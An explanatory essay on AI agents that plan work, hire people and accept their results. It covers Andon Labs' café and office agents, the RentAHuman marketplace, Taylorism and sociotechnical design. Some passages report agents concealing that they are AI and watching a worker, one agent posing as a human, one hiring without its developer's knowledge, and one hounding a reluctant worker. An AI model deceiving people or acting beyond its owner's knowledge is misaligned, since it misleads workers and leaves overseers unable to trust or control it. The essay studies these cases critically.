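# Humans as components in work directed by AI

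## Work systems and AI that assigns work

In early 2026 an AI agent named Bengt hired a man to assemble a gym. The podcast Latent Space describes Bengt as the internal office agent of Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, which had given it a computer, a phone and a camera. Bengt found the worker online, phoned him with instructions, watched his progress through the camera, paid him ten times the minimum wage and posted a favourable review. *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, the company's account, records two faults in how Bengt treated him. It did not tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching. The worker, Vadim, had already guessed that the caller was an AI because it "sounded like a bot", and he had no complaints.

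Role inversion is an arrangement in which an AI system plans work, assigns it to people and accepts the results. Usually, people assign work to software and judge what it produces. Role inversion is new, but the separation of those who plan work from those who carry it out is much older, and researchers have learned a good deal about its effects by studying factories, mines and warehouses.

### AI agents

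An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, payments and web services. A language model on its own only takes in text and returns text. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat an agent as a model within a system that has three other parts. The harness is the software around the model that stores memory, holds passwords and spending limits, and turns the model's output into actions. The environment is whatever those actions change, such as a bank account or a shop. The delegator is the person or institution that sets the objective and grants the authority to pursue it. The model proposes a step, the harness carries it out if the permissions allow, and the model uses the result to propose the next step.

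Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an agent named Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, in charge of nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. According to AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026), Mona's brief instructions were to run the café at a profit, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details, and ask for new tools if needed. Mona set up the electricity and internet contracts, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff on LinkedIn and Indeed. It now messages the baristas over Slack, a workplace chat service. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs builds all its shops and cafés in much the same way, with a lead agent as chief executive and sub-agents for procurement, customers and logistics. The lead agent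 screened the applications for the barista job, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers.

Mona has not managed the stock well. It ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. Some days it misses the bakeries' deadlines, and the baristas have to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told AP that the likely cause is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at one time. Once an old order drops out of the window, the agent has no record of it. A harness with better memory might fix that. By May the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, although much of the spending went on one-time setup costs.

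The amount of authority a system holds does not show how well it uses that authority. Zhu and Cai point out that a weak model can have broad credentials. Mona had the authority to hire people before anyone knew whether it could order bread.

### Task decomposition

An agent with a large goal has to split it into smaller tasks that can be assigned and checked separately, which is called task decomposition. For the gym, these tasks would include finding a worker, agreeing on a time and price, explaining the assembly, inspecting the result and paying for it.

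In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind describe how an agent could divide work among people and AI systems. The agent drafts several plans for dividing the work, matches each plan to the available workers, estimates its cost, duration and chance of success, and picks one while keeping the others in reserve. It marks some tasks for people, either because AI systems are unreliable or unavailable for those tasks or because the field demands human judgement. People differ from AI systems in speed and cost, so marking a task for them involves a trade-off.

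Under a rule called "contract-first decomposition", the agent may hand over a task only if somebody or something can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent keeps dividing the task until available checks can verify every piece.

This is a sensible safety measure for software agents, but when the workers are people, it has the side effect that the methods of checking help determine how large a job each person gets. Tomašev and colleagues do allow for larger jobs. They distinguish "atomic execution", in which the worker follows a strict specification, from open-ended delegation, in which the worker receives an objective and may divide it further. They also want contracts to protect the worker as rigorously as the delegator. However, open objectives are harder to verify, so the rule favours narrow tasks. How strongly it does so will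 depend on what agents can check, and the framework is so far only a proposal.

### What people supply

Bengt needed people for physical work, which is the most obvious reason for an agent to turn to them. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller list, sorting what a person can offer an agent into capabilities, information and authority. Capabilities include judgement, creativity and physical action. Information covers expertise, preferences and local facts that only someone on site knows, such as a barista's knowledge of which cans the kitchen never opens. Authority covers decisions that a person has to approve or answer for.

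Legal standing belongs under that last heading. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked in the AP report who would be to blame if a customer of the café got food poisoning. Software cannot pay damages or appear in court, so the answer has to be a person or a company. An agent can also rely on a person for trust. Zhu and Cai note that it can pay someone for their social influence or for access that depends on their identity.

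An assistant could do the paperwork while people ran the café, so the case for having the agent lead rests on performance rather than need alone. Tang and colleagues base it on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together tended to do better where the people were the stronger party and often did worse where the AI was. Tang and colleagues suspect that the worse results come from leaving coordination to the weaker partner, so their system reverses the roles. The agent keeps a structured profile of each person and calls on that person much as it would call a piece of software. They add that calling people "tools" describes a way of coordinating and does not reduce anyone's authority.

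They tested the idea on 32 participants, half of whom planned trips and half of whom outlined stories. Each participant did two 15-minute tasks, directing the AI in one and being directed by it in the other. When the AI led, the results were better, and participants reported less effort on the kind of task AI excels at. This is evidence that an agent can coordinate well, but it is weaker evidence about employment, because the trip planners were in the position of clients. The agent asked them about their preferences and about trade-offs such as cost against comfort, so they kept a say over what the work was for. Couriers and baristas are seldom consulted in this way, and 15 minutes is too short to show the effects of working under an AI for months.

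Zhu and Cai doubt that agents delegate whole jobs to people. In the systems they reviewed, an agent typically asks a person for a missing fact, an approval or a physical action and then carries on, which they call escalation. This description fits most software in use, but it fits the café less well, because an agent there advertised the jobs, hired the baristas and now supervises them.

### From the planning room to the language model

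The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor gave the separation of planning from execution its classic form. Foremen knew far less about the work than their workmen did collectively, so an employer could only offer incentives and hope for effort, while many workmen, Taylor believed, went as slowly as they dared. His remedy, scientific management, which he set out in full in 1911, was to transfer the workmen's knowledge to managers. Managers would time and study each operation, collect what the workmen knew, and reduce it to rules and formulae. A planning department would then write out every man's task at least a day ahead, specifying what to do, how to do it and how long to take. In a machine shop, the instruction card gave the depth of each cut and the speed of the machine. A man who finished correctly and on time earned a bonus of 30 to 100 per cent.

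Taylor's best-known example comes from the Bethlehem Steel Company at the end of the 1890s, where labourers carried bars of pig iron up a plank into railway cars. A supervisor with a watch told the first recruit when to lift, walk and sit down. By Taylor's own account, a good man's daily output nearly quadrupled after the change, from about 12.5 tons to 47. Daily pay rose by about 60 per cent, from $1.15 to $1.85.

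Taylor described the result as an almost equal division of work and responsibility between managers and men, but the managers did all the planning. He defended this by arguing that the man best suited to carrying iron could not understand the science of carrying it. He also thought a company could use cheaper workers if managers did the thinking, and about 95 per cent of the men on Bethlehem's roughing machines under the bonus system had started as labourers.

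The main reply came from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in Britain, beginning with a study of coal mining that Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth published in 1951. *Socio-Technical Approach*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, traces to that study the practice of treating each production unit as a sociotechnical system, meaning a technical system and a social system that depend on each other. The technical system consists of machines, materials and the order of operations, and the social system consists of the people, their skills, their pay and how they help or avoid one another. Taylor had perfected the technical system and fitted people to it. The Tavistock researchers held that the two systems should be designed together because a change in one affects the other. The Stockholm café is a small example. Slack lets an agent send messages at any hour, which is technically convenient,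 but Mona often messages the baristas outside working hours, which Swedish workplaces do not accept.

In the 2010s, software took over part of the planning room's job. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline workers. According to Tomašev and colleagues' summary of the research, such systems in ride-hailing and logistics allocate and sequence tasks, set performance measures and enforce norms of behaviour, and a growing literature links them to worse jobs, stress and health risks. Crowdsourcing systems of the same period went further by letting programs call on people as a service, on demand. Tang and colleagues observe that those programs typically relied on a fixed task structure or an outside controller. A company had already defined the unit of work as a ride, a parcel or a label on a picture.

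Language-model agents remove that limit, because they can turn a loosely worded goal into tasks that nobody specified in advance. In an early trial, disclosed in June 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines whose agents made all the business decisions. The agents could also use the company's staff, who had installed the machines, in effect as contractors, asking them to restock the machines for a fee.

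In 2026, AI agents began assigning work to strangers as well. Andon Labs opened the Stockholm café and a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, both meant to run without human decision-makers. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes RentAHuman, an online marketplace where agents can hire people for errands. These cases are few, and several come from a single company whose business is stress-testing agents. Evidence from platforms and warehouses covers far more workers and many more years, but the software there decided much less.

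The premise that there are no human decision-makers also needs qualifying. Andon Labs' staff chose to open a café, set its purpose by telling the agent to make a profit, and supplied the money. The agent took over hiring and ordering.

### Jobs and influence

Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista at the café, is not yet worried about being replaced. He told AP that the workers are "pretty much safe" and that middle managers should worry. He may well be right about employment, but a person can keep a job and still lose any say in how the work is done or what it is for.

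According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, people gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation, without a sudden takeover. Role inversion does not fit this hypothesis neatly, because people still take part and the work still depends on them. Taylor's workmen were also indispensable, and their knowledge gave them some control over the pace of work, but they lost that control when the planning department acquired their knowledge.

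When an AI system assigns work, which decisions move and which stay? Do the people doing the work lose skill, pay or say over it as a result? If so, what could help them keep those decisions, or regain the ones they have already lost?

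## What counts as a human component in an AI-directed system

When an AI system assigns work, it makes some decisions and people make others. Eight decisions come up in almost any job. A decision right is the authority to make one of them. The table lists the eight decisions for an invented example, repainting a shop.

| Decision right | What the holder decides | In repainting a shop |
|---|---|---|
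| Purpose | What the work is for | Bringing in more customers |
| Targets | What counts as success | Finishing by Friday for under $2,000 |
| Decomposition | How to split the work into tasks | Treating sanding, priming and painting as separate jobs |
| Assignment | Who does which task | Giving the priming to last year's painter |
| Method | How to do a task | Brush or roller |
| Pace | How fast to work, and when | Two walls a day, with an hour for lunch |
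| Acceptance | Whether the result is good enough | Paying for a wall or asking for another coat |
| Stopping | Whether to halt the work | Calling off the job because of damp |

Role inversion requires an AI system to hold three of these rights: decomposition, assignment and acceptance. The system holds a right if its decision takes effect without a person's confirmation. Zhu and Cai describe delegated authority as ranging from recommendations, through reversible actions that somebody approves, to direct changes in the world. An AI that drafts a rota for a manager to sign has only made a recommendation.

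If the AI lacks any one of the three rights, the arrangement is a more familiar one. If a person has already split the work, the software is a dispatcher. If a person assigns the tasks, the AI is a planning tool. If a person decides whether to accept the results, the AI answers to that person. Tomašev and colleagues make the related point that delegation is more than decomposition because it also transfers authority and responsibility.

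Either a person or the AI can hold each of the other five rights. Owners usually keep the rights to set the purpose and targets. A worker's discretion, the range of choices they may make without asking, depends on who sets the method and pace. Several parties often share the right to stop the work. For example, a painter can walk out, the agent can cancel the job, and the owner can switch off the agent.

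### Emery's two design principles

Whether a person has become a component depends on how the job is designed. In 1967, Fred Emery, a colleague of Eric Trist's at the Tavistock Institute, distinguished two principles for designing work. Trist's *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) explains both.

Any workplace needs spare capacity, which systems theorists call redundancy, because people fall ill and orders change. Under redundancy of parts, a designer breaks the work down until each person has one simple function. The spare capacity then consists of other people, since an unskilled worker in a narrow job is quick to train and cheap to replace. Under redundancy of functions, each person can do several jobs, and the spare capacity consists of skills they are not currently using. When something changes, the group rearranges the work among its members.

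The choice of principle also affects who has control. Trist argues that workers with one narrow skill often cannot deal with the disturbances around them, so the organisation adds supervisors, specialist staff and procedures. It comes to treat a person as an extension of the machine and "an expendable spare part". Workers with several skills can handle more of the disturbances themselves and need less outside control.

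Trist gives an example from a British retail chain in the early 1950s. Each of its small shops had four to six employees with all-round skills, who shared the tasks, and the manager worked alongside them. When the chain enlarged its shops and widened their range of goods, specialised jobs with different statuses and rewards appeared, along with formal controls.

A human component is a person who performs a narrow function that somebody else has specified, is easy to replace, and does not control the overall plan. Being replaceable does not by itself make someone a component. A hospital can replace one surgeon with another, but a surgeon's function is not narrow, and surgeons make many decisions during an operation. The term describes the job, and the person doing it may be capable of far more.

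*Collaborative Capability Design* (Selsky, Ramírez and Babüroğlu, 2012) proposed a third principle, redundancy of potentialities, and applied it to work that spans organisations. Emery's two principles are enough to classify a single job.

Role inversion and component work can occur separately. Taylor's pig-iron carriers were components, but their planners were human. An AI running a chain of shops could give a crew the whole job of repainting one shop, let the painters divide the work as they liked, and judge only the finished walls. The AI would be directing the crew, but none of the painters would be components.

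### Hard cases

| Case | Who splits the work | Who assigns it | Who accepts the result | Role inversion? | Human component? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver using satellite navigation | Software | The driver | The driver | No | No |
| Assembly-line worker | Engineers | Supervisors | Inspectors | No | Yes |
| Ride-hailing driver | The company, in advance | Software | Software, using passengers' ratings | Partial | Largely |
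| User whose agent asks for approval | The agent | The user | The user | No | No |
| Laboratory technician running experiments an AI chose | The AI | The AI or a manager | The AI or a scientist | Only if the AI also assigns and accepts | Depends on the technician's range of tasks |
| Gig worker hired by an agent | The agent | The agent | The agent | Yes | Usually |

A driver using satellite navigation still directs the trip, even though the software issues an instruction at every junction and the driver usually obeys. The driver chose the destination and can ignore any turn, after which the software works out a new route. The same software would produce role inversion if an employer used it to choose the destinations and penalised drivers for leaving the route. Decision rights depend on the arrangement between people and systems, so examining the device alone is not enough to determine them.

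On an assembly line, a machine does set the pace, but engineers chose the speed of the belt. The line has made no decisions.

The ride-hailing driver is harder to classify. The software assigns the driver's work and helps judge it, which Tomašev and colleagues count as AI delegating to humans. But the company, not the software, made the ride the unit of work, so the usual roles are only partly reversed.

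An agent that asks its user for approval raises the opposite problem. A user who can refuse is still in charge, even though giving approval whenever the agent requests it resembles a component's work. Zhu and Cai list several ways this can go wrong. The prompts may be too frequent or too technical, or may arrive after the decision that mattered, and people can get into the habit of approving whatever the agent confidently recommends. A user in that position still has the right to accept or refuse but no longer exercises it.

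Whether a laboratory technician is a component in an AI-directed system depends on more than who chooses the experiments. An AI is an adviser if it proposes experiments but a scientist picks among them and decides whether the data are sound. It directs the work if it sends jobs straight to the technician, decides which results to keep and uses them to plan the next round. Under that arrangement, a technician who only moves plates between machines is a component, but one who maintains the instruments, adapts the procedures and decides when a sample is contaminated has several functions and a good deal of discretion.

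The clearest case of a human component is a gig worker hired by an AI agent. According to Zhu and Cai, an agent can use the marketplace RentAHuman to search for people, post a task, choose an applicant, inspect the evidence the worker submits and release the payment. The worker can turn the task down, but the agent decides what the task is, who gets it and whether the result is good enough.

### Automation, oversight and the reverse centaur

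In role inversion, a machine takes over the management of a task that a person still performs, whereas automation transfers the task itself to the machine. Trist describes studies of chemical plants and power stations from around 1960, in which automation had taken over much of the manual work. The operator now adjusted and interpreted the process and, in Trist's words, "had become a manager of a work system". An agent that hires a courier reverses this arrangement, because the agent plans the delivery and a person carries it out.

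Human-in-the-loop oversight means a person checks what an AI does. According to *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), as AI systems do more of the execution, people take on this role by defining goals, evaluating outcomes and intervening when necessary. *Self++* (2026) proposes a similar role for the user of an agent. The agent drafts a plan, the two revise it until the user endorses it, and the user can pause, override or narrow the task at any time. In such arrangements, the agent does much of the work of breaking down the task, but a person sets the purpose, decides what to accept and decides when to stop.

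Human computation is a form of crowdsourcing in which a program uses people for steps that computers do badly. The workers are often full components, and the program may assign their tasks and check their answers against one another. Human computation is not role inversion, because a person has already split the work into steps.

The concept closest to a human component is the reverse centaur. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow describes a centaur as a person helped by a machine, such as someone driving a car, and a reverse centaur as a person who serves as a machine's helper. His example of a reverse centaur is an Amazon delivery driver, whom he calls "a peripheral for a van". Cameras surround the driver and track their eyes and mouth, while the system reports missed quotas.

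A centaur and a reverse centaur differ in who chooses how to use the machine. *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* describes a freelance writer whose summer reading list, published by Hearst, included books that do not exist. The writer was almost the only author of a 64-page supplement. In Doctorow's view, nobody could have managed that workload without AI, and it left no time for proper checking. Doctorow also used AI for an article, to transcribe 30 hours of podcasts and find a half-remembered quotation, but did so by choice and checked the result against the recording.

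The term "reverse centaur" therefore depends mainly on who controls the method and pace of the work, while role inversion depends on who divides up the work, assigns it and accepts the result. The two can coincide, but do not always. In another of Doctorow's examples, a hospital dismisses nine-tenths of its radiologists and has the rest sign off an AI's diagnoses at speed. The remaining radiologists are reverse centaurs, whose real job is to take the blame for the AI's mistakes, yet on paper they are the ones who accept the AI's work. Vadim, who assembled the gym for Bengt, is a case of role inversion without much of the misery that Doctorow has in mind, since he was well paid and had no complaints.

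"Reverse centaur" also implies that the arrangement is bad for the worker. That may often be true, but it is better to leave that claim out of the definition and test it against evidence.

### Whose orders?

A sceptic could object that the AI does not really direct anyone. Somebody owns it, gave it a goal and can switch it off, so the worker is still taking orders from an owner, and the AI only relays them.

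The objection holds for several of the eight rights. The owner delegates work to the agent but keeps control of the purpose and any targets it has stated, and can still shut the agent down. The owner should also answer for the results, since it chose to let the AI decide.

The owner's orders can leave decomposition, assignment and acceptance open, and often leave method and pace open too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as a transfer of authority to execute a task, and notes that agents work from vague and incomplete instructions, which gives them more discretion. Mona was told to run the café at a profit, but not whom to hire or how many napkins to buy.

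One way to tell whether an AI system manages workers or only relays its owner's orders is to ask whether the owner could have specified each worker's tasks beforehand. A company that writes fixed rules for dispatching parcels could have done so, at least in principle, and its software mostly relays orders. Andon Labs could not have specified the tasks beforehand, so by this test its system was a manager. A system can pursue its owner's goals and still have authority over workers, as human managers do.

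Instructions can also change as they are passed along. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from management theory the idea of a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. If every delegate in a long chain has a wide zone, small misunderstandings of the original intent are passed on unchallenged. They are mostly concerned with software agents, but the point applies at least as well to human components, because a person who sees only one narrow task will find it hard to notice that it no longer serves the owner's purpose.

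The worker has not delegated anything to the agent, either. Zhu and Cai distinguish the people an agent affects from its delegator, and argue that the affected people need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy. Treating the agent as a mere extension of its owner makes it easy to overlook that need.

### Escalation

Zhu and Cai call most agent-to-human requests escalation rather than delegation because, besides facts, approvals and physical actions, an agent may request a password, a ruling on two conflicting policies, or someone to take responsibility for a judgement it cannot make. Nothing they examined, up to the end of August 2026, specified a general way to recruit and pay people for arbitrary work across institutions and to prioritise and check that work.

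Existing technical standards cover only parts of this. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI applications to outside tools, lets a tool's server request information from the user, who can supply it, refuse or cancel. Agent2Agent, a standard for agents to exchange tasks, includes a state in which a task waits for further input. Zhu and Cai regard RentAHuman as an early marketplace interface, not a general protocol.

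These requests differ in who makes the decision. An agent that asks somebody to approve a payment or choose between two policies is handing the decision back to a person, while an agent that asks somebody to carry a box is using that person to carry out a task. The same agent might do both within an hour, so counting how often agents turn to people would be a poor way to judge who is in charge.

It also matters who receives the request. In the software Zhu and Cai describe, the request usually goes to the user, who set the goal and can refuse without losing income. A barista or an errand worker did not set the goal and may need the money.

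The lack of a general protocol probably keeps such hiring rare, since a standard would let any agent hire a person about as easily as it calls software. But an agent can manage without one, as Mona does by hiring and instructing its staff through services built for human employers. Zhu and Cai also do not estimate how common each arrangement is. They have good grounds for saying that escalation is the usual pattern in the systems they reviewed, but an agent that runs a business can do much more than escalate to a human.

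### What people say they want to keep

Surveys give some idea of which rights people would willingly give up. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, for a total of 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task the person would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (everything).

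People wanted the AI to do the entire task in only 15 per cent of ratings, and none of it in only 16 per cent. The average rating was highest for travel (2.40) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Workplace and professional tasks averaged 1.96.

Respondents were less keen on AI taking the lead. On five-point scales, their desire for the AI to lead if they did the task together averaged 2.65, while their rating of how much collaboration the task needed averaged 3.24. Trust in an AI agent alone averaged 3.02, compared with 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a team of both. Those who trusted the AI more, or were happier for it to lead, also wanted it to do more of the task. Those who thought a task needed more collaboration did not want the AI to do any less of it, after the researchers controlled for other factors. People seem to treat how much work an AI does and how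 involved they are themselves as separate questions.

Many respondents described an AI that would do most of the work and leave the last decision to them. One wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". This person would give the AI decision rights over decomposition and method but keep those over acceptance.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour this kind of bounded autonomy, but their figures only partly support this. Just 8.8 per cent of usable answers explicitly reserved review, approval or a final say, while 48 per cent asked the AI to carry out the task or take action itself. Some respondents may have assumed they would have the final say, and the question did not prompt them to mention it. The sample also leans towards enthusiasts, with 62 per cent describing their attitude to AI as positive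 or very positive.

For paid work, Wheeler and colleagues cite a larger study by Shao and colleagues, which covered 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with an AI agent. For nearly half of the tasks, they wanted more human agency than experts considered technically necessary. This suggests workers value having a say in their work for reasons beyond getting the job done, although they may also know of difficulties the experts missed.

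Both studies concern people who hand tasks to an AI or share them with it. Someone who is happy for an agent to book a flight may feel differently about an agent that sets their working hours and decides whether their work deserves pay.

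## What splitting a task does to the people who execute it

A worker who takes a task from an AI agent joins a cycle that is already under way. The agent plans the work, writes a specification for each task, posts or assigns the tasks, receives proof of completion, accepts or rejects each result, and combines the results. The worker reads the specification and supplies the proof but sees little of the rest, and sees even less when the agent divides the job more finely.

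### One envelope, three couriers

Suppose a property company's AI agent has to get a sealed envelope from a suburban print shop to a block of flats across the city by five o'clock. Three short errands would cost less than one long one, so the agent hires three strangers.

| Courier | Instructions | Proof | What the courier learns about the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Collect the envelope from the print shop and leave it in locker 9 at the station | Photo | Where the envelope started |
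| Beth | Take the envelope from locker 9 to a café in the centre | Photo | Two public places in the middle |
| Carla | Take the envelope from the café to the front desk at 40 Mill Street | Photo with location data | Where the envelope ended up |

The envelope might hold invitations to a summer party or notices of a rent increase. Carla might well care which, especially if she has friends in Mill Street, but she couldn't tell from her instructions. If the three couriers met and compared instructions, they could work out the route but not the purpose.

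When an AI agent splits a delivery among several people, only the agent has the complete record. Couriers have always carried sealed envelopes, but an employee of a courier firm can ask a dispatcher about a delivery, and the firm is responsible for the whole trip. Even a freelancer working alone would know both ends of the route.

The agent makes its plan before it hires anyone, so the couriers never see the goal or the alternatives it rejected. The agent also has a good reason to keep their instructions short. Tomašev and colleagues point out that tasks that require a lot of background expose more private information, while tasks that require none are easier to isolate and give to less trusted workers. Beth has no reason to know about the tenants' affairs, but she cannot tell that the café's four o'clock closing time matters because she does not know that Carla has to collect the envelope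 after her.

To find workers on the marketplace RentAHuman, an agent searches a directory by location and hourly rate, according to Built In. It can message one person directly or post a task, which the site calls a "bounty". In *RentAHuman*, a profile by Y Combinator, which invested in the start-up, the co-founder Alexander Liteplo describes this as "turning humans into API's endpoints", meaning addresses from which a program can request a service.

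The agent learns more about the worker than the worker learns about the agent. Workers list their location, skills and rates. They see a task's description but not its aim, and have no reliable way to tell whether a person or a program is hiring them (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*).

After doing a task, the worker has to prove it was done. According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the requester specifies in advance what evidence it wants, and the site holds the payment until the requester approves the work. Smaller markets have tried other rules. HumanPing refunds a requester who disputes a task, and the dispute affects the worker's trust score, according to its *REST API Reference*. BountyBoard protects workers more by paying them automatically if the requester has not decided within 48 hours and by not letting requesters cancel a task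 that somebody has claimed. Practice may differ from these published rules, but they show that a market can split work finely without letting the requester alone decide whether workers are paid.

Finally, the agent puts the results together, using Carla's photo to confirm that the delivery is complete. If the café had closed early and the envelope had arrived a day late, Amir would never have heard about it. People who don't find out how their work turned out have little chance to get better at it.

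### RentAHuman in numbers

RentAHuman launched on 1 February 2026. By mid-March, Built In reports, it had more than 590,000 registered workers and 11,300 active bounties, or about 50 workers for each bounty. Co-founder Patricia Tani confirmed that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs, about one for every hundred people registered. By December, RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles, though a profile shows only that someone signed up.

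The number of bounties probably overstates the number of separate tasks, because one listing can have places for hundreds of people to do the same small task. Mehta and Deshkumar collected every publicly visible listing on 20 February and found 303. The homepage showed 12,049 bounties that day, which is exactly the number of places for workers in those 303 listings.

As far as anyone can tell, most requesters are not AI agents. The site gives each poster an identifier that depends on how they connected. Of the 303 listings, 204 (67.3 per cent) came through the website, 52 (17.2 per cent) through a programming interface and 47 (15.5 per cent) through the Model Context Protocol. Roughly a third came through channels meant for software, but that share doesn't measure how many requesters are AI, because a person can post through those channels and a bot can operate a web browser. One account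 posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests automation, but a simple script that does no planning could do the same.

The site's labels do not settle the question either. The requester was labeled human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through the software channels. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found somewhat more agents in a larger set from the end of May, where 72 of 779 listings carried an agent or bot label. Those 72 listings came from only 20 display names, and nobody had verified the labels.

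A few listings look like an agent dividing up a job. Mehta and Deshkumar describe an account named "Cursor Agent" that posted seven software and design tasks, apparently from inside a code editor and possibly without the developer's knowledge. Another account, connected through the Model Context Protocol, requested delivery of a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time. Mehta and Deshkumar also found requests for help with fraud and other abuse, which workers may not recognise if they see only one piece of the plan.

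Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, spent two days looking for work on the site soon after it opened and earned nothing, according to his account in Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). According to Wilkins, in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, Rogers first asked for $20 an hour, below the site's default of $50, and then for $5. No agent contacted him. He applied for a $10 task to listen to a podcast and tweet about it, and never heard back.

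A third attempt went better at first. An agent offered $110 for delivering flowers to Anthropic and accepted Rogers almost at once. He stopped replying after he discovered that the delivery was a publicity stunt for an AI start-up. The agent sent him ten messages in a day, some only half an hour apart, asking whether the flowers had arrived, and later wrote to his work email. It could tell that the delivery had not happened, but it apparently did not infer that Rogers had learned the job's purpose and no longer wanted to do it.

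The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes Rogers's last job, which was to put up flyers for 50 cents each. His contact changed the meeting point while he was in a taxi on the way there, and when he reached the new address, the flyers were not ready.

Rogers spent only two days on the site, during its first two weeks, so his experience is weak evidence of how it works now. According to Built In, he also found that human founders were closely managing some of the supposedly autonomous bots, so AI did not cause all of his trouble. Still, the shortage of work he found is what one would expect from the site's own figures.

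### The cost of proving that the work is done

Splitting a task into small parts may make the work easier for an agent to check, but the workers have to produce the evidence. A courier who carries an envelope all the way might need to photograph it only once, but if three couriers split the trip, each has to take a photo, and every handover adds a point where someone can dispute what happened.

YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, uses the term "proof burden" for what a listing asks workers to reveal, record or do to show that they completed the task. YeckehZaare's audit covered 981 listings from 31 May 2026, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Two people independently read each listing and recorded 13 features: 11 kinds of evidence, any repeated checks, and whether the task required action in the physical world. A third person settled disagreements. YeckehZaare then removed advertisements, offers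 of services and entries that asked nobody to do anything, which left 779 listings.

Nearly half of these tasks (48.5 per cent) required physical action. Written confirmation was the most common form of proof, at 57.8 per cent, followed by photos at 37.1 per cent. Almost a third (30.9 per cent) required proof of the worker's identity, and 24.4 per cent required the worker to use or verify an account on an outside service. About a fifth (19.4 per cent) required work, availability or evidence on separate occasions.

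The Proof Burden Score condenses these features into a number from 0 to 5. The most demanding requirement sets a base score of up to 4.

| Score | Requirement that sets the base score | Listings with this final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No specified proof, or a brief written acknowledgement | 13.1% |
| 1 | A private written account of the work | 11.3% |
| 2 | A screenshot, photo or other evidence of the product | 12.5% |
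| 3 | Video, a public post, use of an account, location or a purchase | 6.9% |
| 4 | Identity, repeated checks, or physical action with certain combinations of proof | 8.5% |
| 5 | None; a listing reaches 5 only through added points | 47.8% |

A listing gains one point if it asks for more than one kind of evidence, one if it combines physical action with proof or repeated checks, and one if it requires posting publicly or using an account. The total is capped at 5.

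Under these rules, Amir's and Beth's errands each score 3, with 2 points for the photo and 1 for the physical task. Carla's errand starts at 4 because it combines physical action, a photo and proof of location. Two more points would bring it to 6, but scores are capped at 5. Her working day is much like Beth's, except that her phone has recorded where she was.

YeckehZaare calls a score of 4 or 5 severe, and 56.2 per cent of the listings scored that high. Carla's errand is a reason to read that word with some caution. YeckehZaare chose the points and thresholds without asking workers how burdensome they found each requirement. The coding also does not separate proof from the task itself, although the photo is the job when someone is hired to photograph a shopfront. Of the 779 listings, 404 were marked "cancelled", so the audit measures what requesters ask for and not what workers go through.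 The individual features are more informative than the score, since the 438 severe listings contained 154 different combinations of them.

There is no good evidence yet that agents ask for more proof than people do. Listings with an agent or bot label were severe about as often as those with a human label (58.3 against 55.9 per cent). More of the agent and bot listings required physical action (75.0 against 44.7 per cent) and repeated checks (38.9 against 17.3 per cent). But there were only 20 names, and leaving out the listings under a single display name reversed the difference in repeated checks. The burden may come mostly from hiring strangers at a distance for small tasks, whether an agent or a person does the hiring.

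Workers may even have to prove they did a task before anyone has agreed to pay for it. As a test, one of the pair who wrote the February study, Mehta and Deshkumar, applied for a small social media task, did it and sent in a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid.

### How far complex work can be split

A delivery is easy to split because each leg needs only the envelope from the previous one. In design, engineering or writing, the parts depend on one another in ways that are hard to list beforehand. Crowdsourcing researchers spent much of the 2010s finding out how far they could divide such work.

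CrowdForge, a system that Aniket Kittur and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2011, divided work among people using a method for spreading a computation over many machines. For an encyclopedia-style article, one worker wrote an outline, others each found a fact for one of its headings, and another turned the facts under a heading into a paragraph. Five articles about New York City took an average of 36 small tasks and cost a little over $3 each. Readers rated them higher than articles that workers had written alone for similar pay. Splitting a piece of writing among strangers could therefore improve it, at least for short factual articles, though a designer still had to define the stages.

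In 2014, Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford organised freelance experts into flash teams. Each team worked through a chain of tasks, each with a role, an input and an output, and software managed the handovers. A team could turn a rough sketch into a user-tested prototype within a day. Flash teams needed about half the working time of self-managed teams, which is strong evidence for planning work from outside the team.

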